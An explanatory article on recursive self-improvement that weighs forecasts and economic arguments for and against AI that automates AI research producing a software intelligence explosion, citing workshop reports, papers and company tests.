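# Recursive self-improvement: whether AI that automates AI research could design its successors faster than humans can

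## How AI models are built, and what self-improvement would mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Computer scientists have speculated about it since the early 1950s. It became a practical matter only recently, when the companies that make the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, began using those models for much of the work of making their successors. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026 calls this AI R&D (research and development) automation. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Whether AI could take over these tasks too, and whether progress would then speed up, depends largely on what the work involves.

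### From an idea to a working model

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with ideas about what might improve on the last model, such as a change to the network's design or cleaner data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes this as the job of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments and fix what breaks. AI has progressed further with the engineering than with the scientists' work.

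Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of research judgement. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with its model Claude was starting a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the increase is more informative than the win rates themselves. Proposing ideas takes little computing power beyond that needed to run the model.

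The next step is writing the code. AI now writes most of it at the leading companies, and engineers spend more of their time stating goals and reading the output. This step also needs few chips. The limit may soon be human review, which Anthropic expects to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

Researchers then test the idea by training one small model with the change and another without it, comparing the two, and extrapolating to the size they care about. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. At Anthropic, a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out a task on their own, running code as they go) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can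 reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments always carry this risk, so companies also spend heavily on larger ones.

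Most people picture the computing power going into the large training run, in which the network works through an enormous body of text and adjusts itself to predict the next token, a word or part of one. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People decide what goes into it and when to start. AI helps keep the systems running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the one debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. Repairs like this reduce delays but do not make the chips calculate faster.

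After this run, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a researcher. Further training first teaches it to follow instructions, using examples, and then to carry out tasks, through practice. The practice takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task and a way of scoring the outcome. Training strengthens whatever led to a good score. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, for which an expert would assemble the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. Human experts still build many of these environments, but an employee of a frontier company told the 2025 workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone. Models also grade a great many of the answers. Reinforcement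 learning uses chips both to run the model through its attempts and to update it afterwards.

Then the company tests the model's abilities and checks for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Models do much of the marking here as well, while people decide whether the results are good enough for release. Customers and the company's own staff then use the model, though staff often get it before the public does. Staff use it to work on the ideas and code for the next model, which completes the loop. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the successor that takes over its research work.

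### Computing power and what it buys

Computing power, or compute, has three uses. Training compute makes the final model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. These uses compete for a company's chips and budget. In a company where AI does the research, inference compute limits how many AI researchers can work at once and how fast, and experiment compute limits how many of their ideas they can test. A company could therefore have millions of AI researchers who still have to wait to run experiments.

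Better training methods can produce more capable models on the same chips. Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of training compute, and researchers then find a method that reaches the same ability with 50. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If A was 1 before the discovery, it is now 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. A company that still uses 100 units now has an effective compute of 100 × 2 = 200, and gets the model that would have needed 200 units with the old method. If it also triples its chips, its effective compute is 300 × 2 = 600. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or about 6.3, in a year on unchanged chips.

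A is a convenient but rather crude measure. The gains from some advances depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful and small ones when it is not, so no single value of A describes it. A also does not directly measure how much compute a model needs to run, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. And it is unclear how to weigh doing an old task with less compute against doing a task that no earlier system could do, a difficulty Chan and colleagues call frustrating.

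### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an explosive loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), without reference to any of this machinery. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

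Good argued from the premise that a machine *can* design a better one to an intelligence explosion, without stating the assumption that improvements would keep coming at a rising pace. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, Chalmers (2010) identified the most crucial assumption in this step as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after that, with the gains continuing to halve. Even after endlessly many generations, the total gain would be only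 about 21%, so there would be no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

The argument also leaves out time. If each generation is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to produce, the machines improve without limit while the rate of progress keeps falling. Chalmers therefore distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers make for faster designers. If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time, AI designers would need two years for the first doubling, one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and chip manufacturing would constrain the process much sooner. Good's conclusion requires both that gains hold up from one generation to the next and that generations do not take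 too long to produce.

### Help, automation, acceleration, explosion

People discussing self-improvement often conflate four claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI does all of it, that progress speeds up further progress, and that there will be an intelligence explosion. They often wrongly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

AI already helps with AI research, and it could keep helping for a long time without taking over. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. AI may automate writing code and running experiments but not inventing whole research programmes, in which case the unautomated work would limit the speed of progress. Or each time AI takes over a task, people may find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. In this second case, progress might be very rapid even with people still central to it.

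Under full automation, AI systems drive the entire process. AISI and Anthropic reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for this stage, while others use it more loosely for any loop in which better systems are better at building their successors, with or without people involved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical work, instead requires that gains strengthen the capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. By that standard, existing studies have shown systems that, in limited settings, improve how they produce their next updates, but have not established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

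Nor would full automation guarantee acceleration. Imagine that a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do ten times as much work. Progress jumps. But if each further advance is harder to find than the last, and the better systems that result do not add enough research effort to make up for it, the pace sinks again from its new height, with no human being anywhere in the process. (The balance goes by the name of returns to research effort, or r; after full automation, and without other bottlenecks, progress speeds up if r is above 1.)

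Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. The term is central to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) says that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration. The definition allows for human researchers as long as their number doesn't grow, so acceleration could in principle begin before automation is complete, if a fixed staff directed increasingly productive AI systems.

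An intelligence explosion is a much stronger claim. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. In the software-driven version, the acceleration comes from better software alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. They concentrate on that version because a company can use improved software in its research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven explosion needs self-sustaining acceleration, but the acceleration could be self-sustaining and still far too slow to produce an explosion. For example, if the pace of progress rose by 5% a year with no outside help, it would take 14 years to double. The acceleration would also have to last long enough. Computational and physical limits must end it at some point, and nobody knows how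 much progress is possible before then.

### Faster than what?

"Faster than humans" is usually measured against the pace of AI progress with human researchers and today's growth in compute. At ten times that pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The purely human pace can now only be estimated, because the progress we observe today already includes a good deal of help from AI.

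AI progress also depends on growth in compute. Suppose that better algorithms and more chips each triple effective compute in a year, so that together they multiply it by nine. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve ninefold a year, twice their former rate on a logarithmic scale, to keep progress at the same pace. An explosion driven by software alone would require algorithms to improve even faster.

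Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. This is separate from when AI reaches human level, since a takeoff that comes late could still be fast. Estimates have always ranged widely. Chalmers allowed decades for AI to go from smarter than human to superintelligent, but he was being conservative. He thought years would not be unreasonable and noted that some would say days.

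Watching the companies' progress may not narrow the range much. At the 2025 workshop, those who expected slow progress could take models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software tools around the models and wait for better ones. Their disagreement comes from unresolved questions about how AI research works. One is whether systems that write code better than anyone would also be good at choosing which experiments to run. Another is whether new ideas get harder to find faster than better AI adds researchers to look for them. It is also unclear whether more thinking can replace more experiments when chips are scarce, and whether the best new algorithms help only in larger training runs. The pace also depends on how short a generation can become if its main training run takes months, and on how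 much faster progress would be if it relied less on huge data centres.

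## The case that software improvements alone could make progress run away

The strongest case for runaway progress assumes no new hardware. It therefore avoids a common objection from sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who argue that AI, however clever, would still have to wait for chip factories and data centres.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works out the argument in detail, and Chan and colleagues updated it in September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the update, so the papers are better read as two versions of one argument than as independent support for it.

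### How the loop would run

The argument starts from the point where AI can do everything a remote worker at an AI company does, and do it as well as the best human researchers. Chan and colleagues think AI may reach this point in AI research before it does in most other work, because AI research happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is done at companies with unmatched data on how their own staff do it. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last several months.

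A company that has trained such a system can run many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow. Under a standard rule for training language models, a company with 100 times the training compute should make its model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much compute to run, so 100 times the compute can run 10 times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years.

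These copies then look for better software, which covers nearly everything other than the chips, including network designs, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. Some improvements reduce the computing power each copy needs. Halving it lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Other improvements make each copy more capable, and Eth and Davidson think these matter more.

Chan and colleagues estimate that even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a 100-fold increase would take between about eight months and a little over two years, though cheaper hardware accounts for part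 of the fall in price.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show when a growing workforce outpaces diminishing returns. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers |
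|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 6 papers, 3 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.75 papers, 0.8 months | 54 papers, 6.75 months |

Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time. The returns to research effort, r, are about 1.7 in the accelerating case and about 0.6 in the slowing case. If r stayed at about 1.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

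Eth and Davidson doubt that those limits lie just above human level. By rough estimates, the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to become a productive adult, so a human education takes about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26, about 100 times as many. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, AI training could become far more efficient before it matched human learning.

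The model also leaves out the initial speedup from adding many automated researchers at once. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guess that this speedup might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Progress could therefore be fast for a while even if it was slowing down. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, AI capacity would grow about 30-fold in the first year. They very roughly estimate that this is in the same range as recent progress from software and hardware combined.

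### Why leave out the hardware?

Holding the stock of chips fixed makes the case harder to prove, because companies will keep buying chips and AI may help design them. If progress can run away under that assumption, it should run away more easily in practice.

Chan and colleagues point both to how quickly software improvements feed back into research and to how rapidly AI is improving at the kind of work that produces them. They concede that technology has had feedback loops before. Better chips have long run better chip-design tools, but people still did much of the work in each round. In AI research, each software advance could speed up an ever larger share of the work that leads to the next.

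Eth and Davidson also worried that most proposals for governing AI might not work during a software explosion. These proposals rely on counting chips or on special rules for very large training runs, but AI could become far more powerful while the number of chips stayed the same.

### Counting the researchers

To estimate the size of the automated workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

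10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million. A frontier company now employs thousands.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress. Its central estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide mainly because there is no obvious way to convert tokens into human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers. But its GPT-5 model used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives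 100,000. Even this lowest figure is about ten times the total staff of the frontier companies, so the argument doesn't depend on the 20 million figure being exact.

These estimates depend on what AI can do with the tokens. Half a million is the number that models happened to generate in a working day, and they may need far more or far fewer to do an expert's work. Epoch AI stresses that its 7 million AI workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do, and that GPT-5 would fail at many others however long it ran. Chan and colleagues therefore limit their estimate to future systems that match experts and cost about as much to run as today's.

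That second condition could easily fail at first. Models often do better when they think for longer, so the first system to match experts at everything may do it by using enormous amounts of compute on each task. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. If each researcher in the estimate by Chan and colleagues needed 1,000 times more compute, their 20 million would shrink to 20,000. That is still more researchers than any AI company has, but it is a much smaller change.

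Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of the group's research, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold excess in running costs would disappear in 2.7 years. But some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help on a fixed stock of chips. At Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency, it would take about five years, less whatever time the automated researchers could save. So as long as efficiency kept improving, high running costs would delay an explosion more than rule it out.

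Companies may also prefer to use efficiency gains for a better model rather than more copies, and that choice greatly affects how many copies they can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the computing hardware produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Running the 20 million would also take all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which now serves customers. If the company set aside a tenth of it for research, it could run 2 million.

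### Do copies add up like people?

Even if every copy were as good as a top researcher, 20 million of them might not do 20 million researchers' worth of useful work, because different teams may make the same discovery and some experiments cannot start until others finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

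The usual economic models leave out this limit. They include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but in them each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Going from 10,000 researchers to 20 million takes about 11 doublings. If each doubling made progress 20% faster, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.2^11, or about 7.4. Trammell argues that the eleventh doubling may add nothing if nobody has worked out how to divide the research among so many researchers. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them.

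Copies of one model share the same biases, so they are liable to pursue the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein arguing with one Bohr. In other ways, copies should be easier to organise than people, because they start with the same knowledge, can share code and results instantly, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Eth and Davidson note that an AI researcher could make a plan and then copy itself, so that every copy carrying it out already understands it. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from such advantages, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

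If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the original argument is unaffected. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion. But hardly anyone has studied how fast coordination can improve, and we can't determine it from historical data on human researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

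Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on AI policy, describes most research at frontier companies as a grind for small efficiency gains, which should suit a large automated workforce. But its author thinks ten times as many researchers probably wouldn't find ten times the gains each year. If people already find most of the gains that are practical to use, the extra researchers might only double them or raise them by a fifth.

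Counting researchers can also understate the effect of better AI. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, making researchers more capable could speed up progress more than any plausible increase in their number.

### How sure are they?

Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%. This estimate assumes that AI can do all AI research, that the stock of chips then stays fixed, and that people do not intervene to slow progress. They give the figure rather reluctantly, in a footnote, because they don't want readers to become attached to it.

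Chan and colleagues find a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They do not estimate how likely an explosion is. They are more definite about automation, and expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. They also say that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Their call for urgent action is based more on how much is at stake than on confidence that an explosion will happen.

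The best-known forecast of when full automation might arrive is from Clark (2026). In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, he estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027.

He based this on public evidence and on a view of how AI research progresses. Researchers occasionally have a transformative idea, but mostly they scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. AI is already very good at much of this. In one test, Anthropic's models try to speed up the training of a small language model. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The models' average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. AI did less well at a broader task, taking small models through the training that follows the main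 run. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had made. Clark thought even this result was quite meaningful, because those researchers are among the best in the field.

Clark's main doubt was whether AI could be creative enough. He thought that AI research needed some unorthodox ideas and that AI had not yet produced any of great consequence, so he didn't expect full automation in 2027. The signs of originality he could cite came mostly from modest results in mathematics. AI has since solved much harder mathematical problems, though he had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to it. If automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

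Clark's 60% is for AI being able to build a successor, whether or not a software explosion follows, though he did tell Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the pace of AI progress would, if anything, increase. Combining his figure with Eth and Davidson's range gives a probability of 18% to 36% that automation comes by the end of 2028 and then leads to a software explosion. This is only a rough guide, because the two forecasts define automation a little differently.

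### What they concede

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow or stop the loop, including diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining a constant rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easy improvements first. Most estimates for AI software put r above 1, but they are very uncertain.

Research also needs data and compute, and compute does not grow with the number of AI researchers. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research often works the same way, since an agent can quickly test whether a change to the code makes training faster. Biology often requires slow and expensive real-world experiments,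 so a software explosion might make AI superhuman at AI research well before it was superhuman at medicine.

Tasks that prove hard to automate would also limit the speedup. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people had to do the rest, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if all the human researchers worked on the remaining 5%. That limit would rise only as AI took over more of those tasks.

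Finally, some processes take time, especially training new models. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

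## The case that progress will stay gradual

Sceptics of runaway progress expect shortages of compute, data or both to last, though they disagree about which. People who expect runaway progress think AI will find ways around these shortages. Some sceptics think computing power limits progress, so a huge automated workforce on the same chips would achieve little. Others think research would be hard to speed up even with plenty of chips. Neither group of sceptics denies that AI is improving quickly or that it already helps with research.

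### If computing power sets the pace

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week. If the company has 1,000 researchers, each can run one experiment a week, but if it has a million, each can run only one every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. The extra researchers can still help decide which experiments to run, which has some value, but they don't increase the number the chips can run.

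AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, Wiseman and McClements conclude that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should not run any copies of it. They think AI with better research intuition may come soon. On this view, the number of copies a company could run matters less than tests of judgement like Anthropic's, which compared Claude's next steps with those of the company's researchers.

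In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett report that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of the areas of software they compared, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they concede that it can't show how far good thinking could replace them. They also point to US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. A value that low in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI itself.

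*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt that limited compute will keep progress gradual. A larger or cleverer workforce could learn more from the same compute by designing its experiments more carefully, running more of them at small scale, and skipping the ones least likely to work.

Later data weaken another part of Erdil and Barnett's evidence. They noted that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated much of research with only marginal benefits. But in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they would previously have risen in two, which is more than a marginal benefit, though far from an explosion. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive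 Self-Improvement*.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave about a 10% chance that within the next decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He called his arguments against this "not very strong" and thought that, if they failed, a software explosion was about as likely as not. His estimate is lower than Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% partly because only theirs assumes full automation.

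Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15, the chips matched only four million brains. This shortage of computing power is a serious obstacle to automating the world's office work, but a much smaller one to automating AI research, because the frontier companies employ only thousands of people.

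This group does expect change to speed up eventually. Erdil and Barnett predict a "general automation explosion", in which AI spreads through ordinary jobs and the resulting growth pays for more chips, data and research. The economy could then grow at least ten times as fast as today. They think automating ordinary jobs matters more than automating research because formal R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. They also expect many of these jobs to be easier to automate than research. Their detailed example is the medical scientist. They divide the job into 14 tasks and think abstract reasoning alone could handle only six. But AI research doesn't involve lab work such as preparing tissue samples, so the example is weak evidence about when AI could do it.

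### If research itself resists

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that science has a "complexity brake", in response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating technology to bring about a singularity by 2045. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This mattered because they saw few routes to human-level software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists them as understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book.

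Companies have since built very capable AI without a detailed understanding of the brain, so difficulties in neuroscience were a poor guide to AI. The more general claim, that each advance makes the next one harder, may still be right. But it covers only one side of the balance that r measures, because Allen and Greaves had in mind human scientists, who do not multiply with each discovery.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied the complexity brake argument to today's models. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development. But a runaway loop also requires each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last without losing efficiency, and he expects losses throughout.

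Progress may stay gradual partly because of what AI agents can optimise. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers also have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the training after the main run lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML during his PhD, when the software was supposed to find better network designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

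Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot by directing three or four, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem before long. Like Trammell's argument about coordination, this effect is hard to quantify. The last friction Lambert lists, which he considers minor, is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

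He therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He doesn't say on what scale, which matters because effective compute that tripled every year would form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steep curve on an ordinary one. His forecast still allows for AI that could replace most remote workers, but he doubts that automated research will produce the new paradigms that a takeoff would need, such as models that keep learning after training.

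Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both were transformative. They mean the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. New technology takes time to have its effects because people have to learn new skills and change how they work. In a passage O'Reilly quotes, they say they would not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

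Slow adoption explains why a powerful model might take years to change hospitals or law firms. This argument is weaker for an AI company, whose staff have strong reasons to adopt a new model quickly. Narayanan later addressed research more directly in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that the normal-technology framework would remain correct and useful unless there was a discontinuity, and explained why he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement.

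In his latest statement, a reply to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI now does, Narayanan treats automating tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress as separate achievements. His example is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also cites a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. Because progress often becomes clear only in retrospect, a company could increase its output for some time before noticing that it had learned little.

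Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving people the hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He wants people to remain a bottleneck because it keeps them in control, and he suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops, in which AI research runs without people. His forecast therefore depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. If AI could do the work between tasks and a company let it, the bottleneck would disappear.

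### The data bottleneck

Even with enough chips and good ideas, researchers need data to train their models. Forecasters usually credit better algorithms for any progress that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of it comes from better data. He compared two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. Their designs and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Its training data was larger and, more importantly, much closer to the tasks on which people test models, so Millidge likened it to a child whose parents have coached it since birth for one kind of exam.

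This coaching is expensive. In mid-2025 the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Beren could tell, most of it came from AI labs. Doctors and other experts write questions and show their reasoning, while developers build replicas of websites such as Airbnb for agents to practise on. Beren took the need for this coaching as a sign that AI still lacked a general ability to learn. If experts have to cover each skill in turn, progress will probably be slow and costly, with no sudden leap to superintelligence.

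Beren was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposed testing his view by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small experiment like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. That is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from recipes, so data provided roughly two thirds of the gains.

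The result supports Beren, but only at small scale. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of the largest training runs of early 2025. Small models have little spare capacity, so they may benefit more from clean data than large ones do. Some new methods also bring large gains only in bigger runs. Data and recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, compared with an estimated factor of about three for the whole field. The experiment therefore left out much of what drives progress at the frontier, including the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

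If data did drive most of the progress, a shortage of new data could slow further progress. Most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same web crawl, and cleaning a fixed stock of text can only help so much. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI judged that data could keep growing on trend until 2030. An explosion would probably require faster data growth or models that learn more from less data.

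One reply is that AI can also do the research that improves data. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the 2025 workshop on automated AI research, pointed out in response to the experiment that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. So even if most past progress came from data, automation might speed up progress.

Another reply is that AI can make its own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works in mathematics. A model generates many problems and solutions, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so the filtered data can be better than the model's typical output. Agents can also practise in simulated environments far faster than in the real world. The game-playing system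 AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

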